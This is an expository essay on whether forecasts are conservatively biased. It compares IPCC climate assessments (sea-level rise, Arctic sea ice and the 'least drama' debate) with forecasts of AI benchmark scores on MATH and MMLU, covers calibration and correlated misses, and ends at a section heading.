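# Conservative bias in climate assessments and in forecasts of AI benchmark progress

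## When is a forecast biased, and when is it only wrong?

Conservative bias in forecasting is a tendency to predict less change than occurs. Critics have reported it in both climate science and artificial intelligence (AI). In climate science, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that professional norms push scientists' joint reports toward the less alarming answer, a habit they named "erring on the side of least drama". In AI, most forecasts made between 2021 and 2023 of how well systems would soon do on tests of mathematics and general knowledge were too low, often by a wide margin.

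A forecast is wrong when the outcome differs from it, and almost every forecast of a quantity is wrong by some amount. A set of forecasts is biased when its misses fall on one side more often, or by more, than chance would explain. The climate scientist James Hansen had attributed his colleagues' reticence to a wish to avoid mistakes. Brysse and colleagues replied that this wish alone would not produce misses in one direction, since a number that is too low is as much a mistake as one that is too high. Scientists would also have to feel that one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

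### What the two groups predict

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations body that does no research of its own. Every several years, its author teams read the published climate literature and write an assessment, a joint statement of what the evidence supports.

Much of the literature the authors read consists of model runs. A climate model is a computer simulation of air, ocean, ice and land. It takes an assumed path of greenhouse-gas emissions and produces a projection, which is a forecast only if the world follows that path. Modelling groups pool their runs in an ensemble so that researchers can compare them with each other and with observations.

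An assessment adds judgement to model results. Before the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report of 2007, observers had seen parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than ice-sheet models simulated. According to Brysse and colleagues, the report's authors could have used the models with caveats, shown a spread of simpler estimates, or labelled their sea-level figure a probable lower bound. They instead left future changes in ice flow out of the figure. An underestimate can therefore come from the model or from how the authors use it, and the two need different explanations. Professional restraint can directly affect a committee's choice, but to blame it for a model's output, one would have to show that it influenced how the modellers built the model.

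Forecasters of AI progress mostly predict scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that developers use to test their systems. The score is usually the percentage answered correctly. The two benchmarks that matter most here are MATH and MMLU. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes MATH as free-response problems from contests for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. When MATH was released in 2021, the best AI model scored about 7%, while computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams, and guessing gives a score of about 25%. Forecasters normally predict the "state of the art", the highest score that any eligible system will have reached by a given date.

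Forecasting tournaments collect such predictions from many people. Each participant gives a probability, or a spread of probabilities over possible values, and the organisers score it once they know the answer. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had 169 participants, some of them specialists and the rest superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in earlier tournaments (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*). *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants argued with each other for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. The method depends on questions that get an answer reasonably soon. *Improving Judgments of Existential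 Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists slow feedback among the reasons why tournaments work poorly for extreme risks, and feedback is also slow for much of climate change.

### Four meanings of "conservative"

Writers in both fields call forecasts "conservative", and they mean at least four things by it.

People who call a forecast conservative most often mean that its central estimate was too low, which is more plainly called underprediction. In 2001 the IPCC's Third Assessment Report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but Brysse and colleagues note that it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. AI forecasters use the word the same way. By early March, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) used the phrase "clearly too conservative" for the writer's own mid-January forecast of how long a software task AI systems could manage with even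 odds of success.

A range can also be too narrow to include extreme outcomes, even when its centre is reasonable. For the best MATH score in 2024, the AI specialists in the XPT gave a median of 80%. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had commissioned some of the first forecasts on the benchmark, gave 80.7%. But the specialists gave only a 5% chance to a score above 95%, while Steinhardt gave the same chance to a score above 97.5%. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that a year later, forecasters on the public site Metaculus gave a 15% chance to a score above 95% and a 7% chance to one above 97.5%. Steinhardt thinks most novices underestimate how wide such a range has to be.

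Forecasters can also decline to give a number at all. The standard example is the 2007 decision not to estimate how ice flow would change. The published range for sea-level rise by 2100 was 0.18 to 0.59 metres, with caveats, and it assumed that the ice sheets' flow would contribute about as much as it already did. Brysse and colleagues call declining to estimate "the ultimate version of under-prediction", which seems to merge omission with under-prediction. An omitted quantity has no value that can turn out too low, though a reader who takes the remaining range as complete will expect too little sea-level rise.

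Cautious wording is a separate issue, because the probability behind it may be sound. The same 2007 report judged it "more likely than not" that humans had contributed to the increase in intense tropical storms, a phrase that means a probability above 50% but sounds noncommittal. Brysse and colleagues compared this judgment with a later review by ten specialists with differing views and found the IPCC, if anything, slightly more forceful. Hesitant wording may leave the public less worried than it should be, but it does not make the forecast itself less accurate.

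### How to read a forecast distribution

To tell a low centre from a narrow range, one needs the whole forecast. In July 2022 Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, published his for the best MATH score as of 30 June 2023:

| Percentile | MATH score |
|---|---|
| 10th | 55% |
| 33rd | 66% |
| 50th (median) | 73% |
| 80th | 84% |
| 90th | 90% |

A forecast's percentiles show how likely the forecaster thinks the result is to fall below each value. Steinhardt's 10th percentile was 55% and his 90th was 90%, so he thought there was one chance in ten of a score under 55% and one in ten of a score over 90%. His median was 73%, so he thought the score was as likely to be above 73% as below it.

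The actual score was 69.6%. Steinhardt calculated that this fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had slightly overestimated progress. The forecast was not a bad one, although its median was off by more than three points.

A forecaster gives an outcome above their 95th percentile only one chance in twenty. In the first stage of the XPT, the superforecasters put their 95th percentile for the record MATH score in 2024 at 55%, though they raised their forecasts in a later stage. The record had already reached 69.6% in June 2023, with a year to go, and a record score cannot fall, so the outcome was certain to exceed their first-stage 95th percentile. One such miss is still only weak evidence of bias. Even a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right will see about one outcome in twenty land above the 95th percentile, and over twenty unrelated questions the chance of at least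 one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Judging calibration takes many forecasts. For a calibrated forecaster, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, half of all outcomes fall below the forecast median, and one in twenty falls above the 95th percentile. If the forecast ranges are too narrow, too many outcomes land outside them at both ends, whereas a directional bias makes outcomes fall mostly on one side of the median. Both faults can occur together, which makes the misses on one side look extreme.

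A forecaster can be well calibrated without being accurate. Someone who says 50% to every question, when half the answers are yes, is calibrated, but their forecasts are useless for telling which answers will be yes. In one contest between professional forecasters and AI bots, Metaculus found that the professionals and the best bot were both well calibrated. The professionals won because they gave higher probabilities to events that happened and lower ones to events that didn't.

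Judging whether a forecast was biased also requires knowing when it was made. On the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), the crowd's final forecast had a median of 95.1% and an interquartile range of 92.9% to 97.2%, and the actual score was 94.8%. But the question stayed open until it resolved on 1 January 2025, so forecasters could revise as new scores came in, and the accuracy of their final forecast doesn't show how well they foresaw progress in 2021.

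### Why a forecast and an outcome disagree

In *Predicted Arctic sea ice trends over time*, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2025) lists three possible causes of a gap between model and observation: the observations are faulty, the model is faulty, or the comparison is unsuitable. He had illustrated all three in a 2013 post on the blog RealClimate. One satellite temperature record was wrong because its compilers had not allowed for the decay of the satellites' orbits. Models persistently simulate two bands of tropical rainfall instead of one. And satellites cannot detect low clouds beneath high ones, so even a perfect model's count of low clouds will differ from a satellite's unless the modeller excludes the hidden clouds.

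Benchmark forecasts can have these problems too. If developers train a system on the test questions, its score is a faulty observation, so the rules for the MATH forecasts forbade it. Comparing a forecast with the result is also difficult when people disagree about which results count. Shortly after the June 2023 deadline, a paper reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code. Readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether such a result would be eligible, and one objected that the questions had assumed no calculator. A year earlier, Steinhardt had listed calculators among the likely sources of improvement. The same forecast could be well above or well below the outcome depending on whether the rules allowed such tools.

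In a human forecast, the model is the forecaster's reasoning, which can be faulty even when the forecast is close. When Steinhardt reviewed a forecast of his that had narrowly missed, he found two oversights that partly cancelled out. He had forgotten that larger models would also be trained on more data, which made his forecast too low, and that the next model to set a record might have less specialised mathematical training than the last, which made it too high.

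Chance should count as a fourth cause, since it can produce a gap between forecast and observation even when the instruments, the model and the comparison are all sound. Climate scientists call it internal variability. The ocean and atmosphere fluctuate on their own, which can speed up or hide a trend for decades. Averaging an ensemble of model runs smooths out these fluctuations, but the Earth's observed record is a single run that includes them. In 2013, Schmidt treated this as a kind of misleading comparison. In his 2016 post *Comparing models to the satellite datasets*, he asked for graphs that separate the uncertainty due to "weather" from the uncertainty due to flaws in models or data. That separation is more useful here.

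A single date can also determine whether an AI forecast is too low or too high. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on technical text, raised the record on the MATH benchmark from about 7% to 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due. The forecasters had expected about 13%, which was too low but would have been too high if Google had published a day later.

Separating the causes requires examining each case. For Arctic sea ice, Schmidt concludes that the model was very likely at fault. An older ensemble gave an average September loss of 4.5% a decade, compared with an observed 11%, and only five of its 46 runs lost more than 10%. That is uncommon but doesn't rule out chance, and the spread between runs also reflects differences between models. Much of the support for his conclusion comes from other evidence. The measurements were not in serious doubt,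 the models had known defects in their treatment of ice, and the models that got the amount of ice wrong tended to get the trend wrong too.

### Why related misses count for less

Suppose that four forecasts are unbiased, in the sense that each is as likely to come out too low as too high, and that they have nothing to do with one another. The probability that all four come out too low is

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16, or about 6%.

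That probability is small enough to make us suspect bias. But suppose a single event, such as a technical breakthrough, decides all four outcomes, so that the forecasts are all too low if it happens and all too high if it doesn't. The probability that all four are too low is then close to 1/2, the same as for a single forecast.

Four low misses are stronger evidence of bias if they are independent than if one event caused them all. Suppose each forecast by a biased forecaster has an 80% chance of coming out too low, compared with 50% for an unbiased one. If the misses are independent, the probability of four low misses is about 41% (0.8⁴) with biased forecasters, which is 6.6 times the 1/16 probability with unbiased ones. If one event determines all four outcomes, the probabilities are 80% and 50%, a ratio of only 1.6, because three of the four misses add no evidence. Real cases lie somewhere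 between. If there is an even chance that one event determines all four outcomes, and they are otherwise independent, unbiased forecasters will miss low on all four about 28% of the time.

In both fields, forecast misses are often connected. Minerva's strength in mathematics carried over to the science questions in MMLU, where it scored 75.0%, compared with 54.9% for the overall record holder at the time. Steinhardt calculated that combining the two models would add 6.7 points to the overall MMLU score, so a forecaster who overlooked Minerva risked underpredicting both the mathematics test and MMLU. Similarly, if seventy people underpredict the same score, their misses are not seventy independent pieces of evidence of bias.

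Brysse and colleagues cite a review which found that the upper ocean had taken up more heat than earlier calculations implied and that the sea had risen faster than projected. Water expands as it warms, so the extra heat explains part of the extra rise. The review used much of the same data as an earlier one with similar findings, and Brysse and colleagues take the agreement of two separate teams as support. That agreement guards against a mistake by either team, but it isn't a second independent test of the projections.

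A result far beyond a forecast's 95th percentile counts against that forecast, whatever caused the miss. But the number of related misses cannot show that the forecasters are biased in one direction.

The same caution applies to asking whether low forecasts in climate and AI have one cause. The two records would look alike even if a coarse model of sea ice had produced the climate errors and an unexpected breakthrough had produced the AI errors. Better evidence would come from cases where the possible causes would have different effects. If norms of restraint are responsible, they should most affect scientists who sign a joint public report, and interviews or drafts might show that some privately expected more than they published. Forecasters paid only for accuracy should then do better. If the cause is a method, such as extending a slow past trend, the errors should appear in both groups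 and shrink when they change the method. The XPT participants who underpredicted AI scores also overestimated how fast clean hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide from the air would progress, which a general reluctance to predict change would not explain.

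## What is the evidence that climate assessments err on the side of least drama?

Brysse and colleagues argue that climate assessments have underpredicted change more often than they have overpredicted it. They suggest this happens because scientists value restraint and distrust emotion in their professional work, and so demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one. They accept that the pattern could be real and have some other cause, and offer their explanation as one plausible factor among several.

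"Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?" is chiefly about the IPCC's Working Group I, which assesses the physical science. It suggests that scientists may be more prone to understatement when they draft a joint report than when they work alone.

### Hansen's "scientific reticence"

James Hansen had made a similar complaint six years earlier in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (Hansen, 2007). He recalls being questioned in a lawsuit that car makers had brought against California's air-pollution regulator. Hansen had asserted that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing, and the car makers' lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who agreed in public. He couldn't do so on the spot, although scientists in the field had seemed deeply concerned in conversation and by e-mail.

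Hansen suspected that what he called the John Mercer effect made scientists reticent. In 1978 Mercer had warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. As Hansen remembers it, the scientists who called Mercer alarmist seemed more authoritative, and those who urged caution had more success getting funding. The US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund Hansen's research after he published a paper on the effects of fossil fuels in 1981. These are one participant's memories, and Hansen conceded that he could not see how to prove that reticence existed.

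His colleagues may also have had scientific reasons to hold back. To illustrate how ice loss might accelerate, Hansen supposed that the ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that the amount would double every decade. By 2095 the total would be

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 cm,

or about 5 metres, half of it in the final decade. The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. If the amount doubled every twenty years instead, the same sum would come to about 52 cm. Hansen admitted that he couldn't prove his choice of ten years, but he was confident that it was far better than assuming a steady loss. Replying on RealClimate (2008), Pfeffer and colleagues, who had published their own limits on ice loss, objected to treating such a hypothesis as a supported theory before anyone had tested it. They had no general aversion to high numbers. RealClimate (2010) lists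 their 2008 paper among several which concluded that the sea could rise by more than a metre by 2100.

Brysse and colleagues' idea is closer to Hansen's than they suggest, although they distinguish it from a plain fear of being wrong. Hansen had already written that the danger of "crying wolf" feels more immediate than that of "fiddling while Rome burns", so he too was describing a fear of one particular kind of error. He also suggested that reticence may come from the scientific method itself. Hansen argued from personal experience, and Brysse and colleagues mostly added evidence by looking at how earlier projections had turned out.

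### What the reviews found

They relied on reviews by others for that. Rahmstorf, Cazenave and colleagues (2007), in *Recent Climate Observations Compared to Projections*, checked the IPCC's 2001 projections against measurements since 1990. Pielke (2008), in a one-page letter titled *Climate predictions and observations*, extended the comparison to every IPCC assessment since the first. A committee of the US National Research Council briefly addressed the question in a 2009 report about reorganising federal climate research. An international group also published the *Copenhagen Diagnosis* in 2009, an update to the IPCC's 2007 assessment based on hundreds of newer papers.

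| Review | Sea level | Surface temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Rahmstorf and colleagues (2007) | Rose 3.3 mm a year in 1993–2006; the IPCC's best estimate was below 2 mm | Rose 0.33 °C in 16 years, in the upper part of the projected range |
| Pielke (2008) | Rose faster than forecast in two of three earlier reports, but slower than in the 1990 report | Rose less than the 1990 forecast, and in line with later ones taken together |
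| National Research Council (2009) | In the upper part of the projected range | In the upper part of the projected range |
| *Copenhagen Diagnosis* (2009) | Rose 3.4 mm a year over 15 years, about 80% above projections | Rose 0.19 °C a decade, as projected |

On sea level, the four publications largely repeat one finding. The Potsdam Institute's *Updated graphs of Rahmstorf et al. (Science 2007)* gives the IPCC's best estimate for the satellite period as 1.9 mm a year. The observed rates of 3.3 mm and 3.4 mm are 74% and 79% above that. So the "80%" in the *Copenhagen Diagnosis* is the gap Rahmstorf and colleagues had already reported, with a slightly longer record. The National Research Council's committee cited their paper for both sea level and temperature. Pielke's letter covered nearly the same years, 1990 to 2007.

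The gap was real and persisted when the Potsdam Institute added data up to late 2010. But measured sea level followed the upper limit of the 2001 projections, which the IPCC had set to allow for uncertainty about ice on land, so the central estimate was too low but the range was just wide enough. Rahmstorf and colleagues also warned that the period was short and that natural swings could have caused much of the discrepancy. By their account, the largest contributions to the fast rise came from the expansion of warming seawater and from glaciers outside the polar regions, while the ice sheets' share was small but growing. Ice loss from Antarctica and Greenland, which Brysse and colleagues name as one cause of the shortfall, can therefore explain only part of it.

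The evidence from temperature weakened within a few years. Rahmstorf and colleagues had suggested natural variability as the first candidate explanation for the rapid warming they saw, and a few cooler years soon supported that explanation. The trend from 1990 to 2006 was 0.22 °C a decade. By 2010 it had dropped to 0.17 or 0.19 °C, depending on the dataset, which was within the IPCC's projected range of 0.15 to 0.20 °C. Pielke (2013) then found warming below the projections in all four IPCC reports, and about half the rate projected in the 1990 report, but noted that the result depends on the period chosen. Within about six years, reviewers had found warming to be on the fast side of the projections, in line with them and below them. The record was too short to settle whether the IPCC's temperature projections were biased in either direction.

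Brysse and colleagues also report overpredictions. The IPCC's 1990 report forecast more warming and a faster rise in sea level than occurred, and in 1992 NASA scientists warned of an Arctic ozone hole that did not form that spring. The 1990 temperature error may be partly due to an unsuitable comparison. Stefan Rahmstorf (2008), in *Model-data-comparison, Lesson 2*, objected that the 1990 scenario was not directly comparable with the real climate because it included greenhouse gases but not aerosols, airborne particles that on balance cool the planet. He also criticised Pielke for drawing each projection as a single line without its uncertainty range. That criticism is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who quotes the 80% gap in sea level without mentioning the upper limit.

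Some of the other evidence has little to do with how scientists treat alarming results. *Climate Scientists Erring on the Side of Least Drama* (dana1981, 2013) quotes the National Research Council's committee, which noted that the IPCC's projections assumed China's emissions would grow 3 to 4% a year, when a later inventory found 10 to 11%. This was a mistake about China's economy and energy use. Brysse and colleagues also cite a 2008 study whose author found the climate literature's use of words such as "catastrophic" and "irreversible" reasonable. That study counts against the charge of exaggeration, but it doesn't show that scientists underpredicted.

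Permafrost is a better example. Frozen ground holds an estimated 1,672 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere, and thawing could release some of it as greenhouse gases. No IPCC projection up to 2007 included this effect, so the projections were too low in that respect. The *Copenhagen Diagnosis* also found that Arctic sea ice had shrunk and rainfall in wet regions had intensified, both faster than expected. Models had underestimated these two changes, and a committee's caution can't directly explain that.

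The reviews are therefore fairly good evidence that the IPCC had not exaggerated. The evidence that it generally underpredicts is weaker, because it depends heavily on one sea-level comparison, on sea ice and on processes that models left out. To tell whether a dislike of drama influenced the assessments, we have to examine a choice that people made, and the best-documented one concerns sea level.

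### The sea-level range of 2007

The West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock well below sea level and contains enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. Its ice flows into floating shelves, which hold back the ice behind them. In early 2002, a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. In a 2007 article in *Science*, Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues pointed out that ice-sheet models simulated neither the rapid collapse of ice shelves nor their role in holding back ice.

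The IPCC judged in 2001 that the ice sheet would be stable until 2100, and gave a very uncertain upper limit for how fast it might disintegrate after that. New observations undermined this judgement while the next team was writing the 2007 report. Brysse and colleagues list four options that the team considered. The team rejected the existing ice-sheet models, even with warnings attached, because their treatment of ice flow had proved unreliable. It decided against publishing several simpler estimates, partly because the research was still emerging and had not yet passed peer review. It also considered calling its figure a probable lower bound.

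The team calculated the contributions to sea-level rise that it could estimate reasonably well: the expansion of seawater, the melting of mountain glaciers and the surface melting of the ice sheets. It then added a small constant amount for ice flow, which gave the range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres.

Some journalists misread the result, reporting that the IPCC had cut its upper limit from 88 cm in the 2001 report to 59 cm. RealClimate (2007) explained that the older figure had allowed for uncertainty in ice flow. The new figure left this out because scientists now considered the problem more uncertain and possibly more serious, and the omission lowered the published number.

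The 59 cm was also not a full upper limit, because it covered only 5.2 °C of warming and ended in 2095. In a post on RealClimate (2010), Rahmstorf added 15 cm to cover the IPCC's own upper figure of 6.4 °C and 5 cm to reach 2100, for a total of 79 cm. He then added 50% to correct for the models' underestimate of past sea-level rise, which gave 119 cm. The first adjustment only completes the IPCC's own calculation, but the second makes the bolder assumption that the models will keep underestimating the rise by the same proportion.

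The authors' summary did warn that changes in ice flow could increase future sea-level rise and that there was "no consensus on their magnitude". In interviews with Brysse's team, several authors defended the decision as the best judgement possible with the information they had. The glaciologist Richard Alley, one of the lead authors, told a journalist in 2007 that many people had wanted the authors to extrapolate. He said "We dug our heels in" because they didn't know enough to give an answer.

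Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that the team could have drawn on past observations or asked experts for their estimates, and that policymakers remember the numbers in a summary but forget the caveats. They blamed the IPCC's emphasis on consensus. A letter to *Science*, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), called several of their statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led Working Group I to understate the risk.

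O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, studied the decision through interviews and IPCC documents. All three also wrote the 2013 paper with Brysse, so this study is not an independent check on that one, though its emphasis is different. They conclude that agreement broke down mainly because of new data, but also for organisational reasons, including new writing teams, a new chapter structure and the IPCC's higher public profile. None of their interviewees mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. They allow that the IPCC authors may have been right not to force an agreement that didn't exist. The climate scientist Judith Curry (2012), who quoted the study at length in a blog post, *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, saw no misconduct in what it described. She blamed overconfidence in the 2001 report and the failure of the 2007 authors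 to explain clearly what had changed.

O'Reilly and colleagues also found that other IPCC teams had handled similar uncertainty differently. Working Group II, which assesses the effects of climate change, gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea-level rise and stated its confidence in that range. The team that assessed climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, published the full, wide range of estimates with probabilities. So neither the IPCC's procedures nor scientists' general habits made the sea-level team's choice inevitable.

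### Dislike of drama, or preference for calculation?

Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, accepts that IPCC report writers have made missteps, but he calls the examples from Hansen and from Brysse and colleagues "weak tea" as evidence of a bias against drama. He thinks they show a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. On this reading, the 2007 team left out rapid ice flow because it could not calculate it, and would also have left out a process it could not calculate that had no alarming consequences.

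Schmidt adds that many scientists willingly make dramatic predictions. Some forecast the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice in the 2010s by extending a curve, and others forecast imminent global cooling in 2008. Schmidt and other critics attacked the sea-ice forecasts for lacking a physical basis, and he says fear of drama had nothing to do with it. Rahmstorf replied in a comment under the post that such predictions are exceptions, and that scientists who make them risk ridicule from colleagues and a loss of credibility. He also thought that writing by consensus favours whatever most participants can accept. The claim of Brysse and colleagues is mainly about joint assessments, which are written this way, so a few outspoken individuals do not refute it.

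Schmidt also complains that the idea is hard to disprove, since reticent scientists won't admit to reticence. Brysse and colleagues can answer that at least one person described it to them. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said in a 2009 interview that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios were worse than those in its report. The hypothesis predicts such a gap between private belief and published text. But this is only the impression of one person, who was known for work on ozone, not ice sheets.

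In the sea-level case, it is hard to tell a dislike of drama from a preference for calculation. Rapid ice flow was both alarming and impossible to calculate well, so either motive would lead a committee to leave it out. The options that the authors rejected are better evidence for distinguishing the two.

Brysse and colleagues describe the chosen option as "inherently less alarming than the available alternatives". That is doubtful for the first alternative, the existing ice-sheet models. They simulated much slower change than observers had seen, so they would probably have given a lower figure than carrying the observed rate forward. A team looking for the least dramatic number could have kept the models and pointed to precedent. The assessment team dropped them because they were unreliable, which fits Schmidt's reading.

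The missing "lower bound" label is harder for Schmidt to explain. Adding it required no further calculation, so a preference for numbers cannot explain why the authors omitted it. A dislike of drama could, but so could ordinary scientific doubt. Some experts thought the acceleration of ice flow in West Antarctica might be temporary, and one Greenland glacier had already slowed again. To call the range a lower bound, the authors would have had to judge that ice flow was unlikely to slow.

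The clearest test would be how an assessment treats an alarming result that scientists were able to calculate, and Brysse and colleagues offer an example. A large computing experiment with simplified climate models gave a probability of nearly 5% that climate sensitivity exceeds 8 °C, compared with the usual estimate of about 3 °C. The 2007 report did little to pursue the physical implications. A preference for results that can be calculated would not explain that neglect. Doubts about the simplified models might, however, and the report did publish a wide spread of sensitivity estimates.

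On balance, Schmidt's explanation fits the sea-level decision better. The authors abandoned a model-based estimate when observations contradicted it, and the interviews point more to new data and disorganisation than to a wish to avoid alarm. That weakens the case for Brysse and colleagues' proposed cause, but it does not make 0.59 metres a reliable upper limit. Urs Neu, another commenter on Schmidt's post, noted that leaving out whatever models cannot simulate may itself give a biased impression of the worst case. RealClimate had judged in 2007 that the uncertainty about the ice sheets lay entirely on the side of a greater rise. If that was right, leaving it out made the range too low, regardless of the authors' motives.

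## Why did Arctic sea ice shrink faster than models projected, and what has it done since?

Arctic sea ice reaches its maximum extent in March and its minimum in September. Satellites have observed it almost daily since 1979, so researchers have an unusually good record for checking projections. In the 2000s the September ice shrank much faster than most models had simulated. This mismatch became the best-known example for the least-drama hypothesis, even though the projections came from models and not from a committee's judgement.

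Scientists measure sea ice by extent and by area. Extent is the total size of all ocean grid cells with at least 15% ice cover, while area counts only the ice itself. A 100 km² cell that is half covered adds 100 km² to the extent and 50 km² to the area. The two measures shrink at slightly different rates, which matters when comparing models.

### The 2007 comparison

*Arctic sea ice decline* (Stroeve, Holland and colleagues, 2007) drew attention to the problem by comparing observed September ice extents from 1953 to 2006 with model simulations. The observations combined the satellite record with older reports from ships, aircraft and early satellites. Of 18 models from the set behind the IPCC's 2007 report, the paper kept the 13 whose average September extent for 1953–1995 was within 20% of the observed average. For the years after 2000, the simulations assumed "business as usual" emissions.

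| Period | Observed loss per decade | Average loss in the models | Runs close to the observed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–2006 | 7.8% | 2.5% | None |
| 1979–2006 | 9.1% | 4.3% | 5 of 29 |
| 1995–2006 | 17.9% | 6.6% | 6 |

Over the full period, even the fastest model run lost only 5.4% of its sea ice per decade. By 2006, observed ice loss was about 30 years ahead of the model average.

One of the two explanations Stroeve and colleagues considered was chance. Between 1989 and 1995, an unusually strong winter wind pattern pushed much of the Arctic's thick, old ice into the Atlantic, and the thinner ice that remained melted more easily in later summers. But when they ended the comparison in 2001, before the largest losses, the observed decline was still 6.9% a decade, compared with a model average of 2.2%.

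The other explanation was that the models responded too weakly to greenhouse gases. Most ignored the mixture of thick and thin ice within a grid cell, although thin ice melts first and exposes dark water that absorbs more sunlight. Many also simulated the ocean's currents and layers poorly. All five runs that came close to the observed loss for 1979–2006 were from two models with relatively detailed treatments of sea ice. That favours the second explanation, though two models are a small sample.

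### How to split a trend into two parts

The forced trend is the part of the sea ice trend that greenhouse gases and other outside influences cause. The rest is internal variability. Researchers can't observe the two separately, so they estimate the forced part from models and subtract it from the observed trend.

Suppose a group runs one model five times, with the same greenhouse gases but slightly different starting conditions, and September ice shrinks by 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7% a decade. The average, 4%, estimates the forced trend. Internal variability adds or removes up to 3 points in these runs.

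If the real ice shrinks by 6% a decade, subtracting the model's forced trend of 4% leaves 2 points for variability, so two-thirds of the loss is forced. If the real ice shrinks by 10%, the same subtraction leaves 6 points for variability, and only 40% of the loss is forced. But 6 points is twice as large as any fluctuation in the five runs. The real climate may have had a very unlikely fluctuation, or it may fluctuate more than the model does. Or the forced trend may really be 8%, in which case variability added 2 points, which is within the range of the runs, and 80% of the loss is forced.

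Stroeve and colleagues faced the same ambiguity. They first divided the average model trend by the observed one:

1953–2006: 2.55 ÷ 7.77 = 33%
1979–2006: 4.26 ÷ 9.12 = 47%

A second estimate came from subtracting the models' average change from the observed extent year by year and fitting a new trend to what was left. It attributed 38% of the ice loss since 1953 and 57% of the loss since 1979 to greenhouse gases and other outside influences. Together with the first estimate, this gave ranges of 33–38% and 47–57%.

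These percentages hold only if the model average has the forced trend right, which was the point in dispute. If the models respond too weakly to greenhouse gases, the calculation attributes to variability some of the ice loss that those gases caused. To check for this, Stroeve and colleagues also subtracted the model average from each individual run. For 1953–2006, no run had a leftover trend as steep as the one in the observations. The models therefore either fluctuated too little or responded too weakly to greenhouse gases. If they responded too weakly, the forced share would be higher than the calculated percentages.

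### Three generations of models

Stroeve and colleagues used runs from CMIP3, a phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which modelling groups around the world carry out the same experiments. Schmidt compared CMIP3 and its two successors, CMIP5 and CMIP6, with observations for 1979–2024. The last column below shows his model averages divided by the observed loss.

| Generation | Measure | Average September loss per decade | Observed | Share of observed loss |
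|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 (about 2003–04) | Extent | 4.5% | 11% | 41% |
| CMIP5 (about 2011–13) | Extent | 8% | 11% | 73% |
| CMIP6 (models developed up to about 2018) | Area | 11% | 13% | 85% |

Five of the 46 CMIP3 runs (11%) lost sea ice faster than 10% a decade, compared with nearly 40% of the 107 CMIP5 runs and 40% of the CMIP6 runs. The CMIP5 and CMIP6 figures are not quite equivalent, because the CMIP6 runs use ice area, which actually shrank by 13% a decade. A CMIP6 run can therefore exceed 10% and still lose ice too slowly.

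Schmidt found no single change that explains the progress. Modellers improved the simulated physics and movement of the ice, used finer grids, and reduced errors in the background climate. For CMIP6, they also improved the data on outside influences, for example by including soot, which darkens snow and ice, making them absorb more sunlight.

CMIP6's agreement with the observed decline is still a weaker test of the models than CMIP3's disagreement was. The CMIP3 groups finished before the rapid losses became apparent, so later observations could show their projections to be wrong. Schmidt writes that the CMIP6 groups were "well aware" of the mismatch. A group that tries several versions of its ice physics will probably prefer one that gives a realistic decline, so the record can influence the choice even if nobody deliberately adjusts the model to match it. A good match may therefore reflect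 better physics or errors that cancel.

Notz and SIMIP Community (2020) found signs of such cancelling in *Arctic Sea Ice in CMIP6*. They measured how much September ice each model lost per ton of human carbon dioxide emissions between 1979 and 2014. The observed loss is about 2.7 m² per ton. After allowing for internal variability and measurement error, they accepted anything from about 1.4 to 4.1 m² as plausible, and 28 of 40 CMIP6 models fell within that range. The highest acceptable loss is about three times the lowest.

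The models did much worse when Notz and his colleagues measured ice loss per degree of global warming. Only 11 of the 40 CMIP6 models fell in the plausible range, compared with 9 of 40 CMIP5 models and none from CMIP3. Thirteen CMIP6 models simulated both a plausible loss of ice and a plausible rise in global temperature. Most of the others either simulated a realistic loss of ice because they overestimated warming, or simulated realistic warming but too little ice loss.

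Notz and SIMIP Community also could not tell whether better physics had produced the improvement. The modeling groups had received new data on outside influences, and the warming effect of ozone was about 80% larger in the CMIP6 data than in CMIP5. Such revisions alone might make a model with unchanged ice physics lose more ice.

Newer models also project an earlier loss of summer ice. The CMIP3 models projected the first practically ice-free September anywhere from 2050 to well beyond 2100, while the great majority of CMIP6 runs project it before 2050, even with low emissions. "Practically ice-free" conventionally means less than 1 million km² of ice, since some will survive longer along the northern coasts of Greenland and Canada.

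### The forecasts that were far too early

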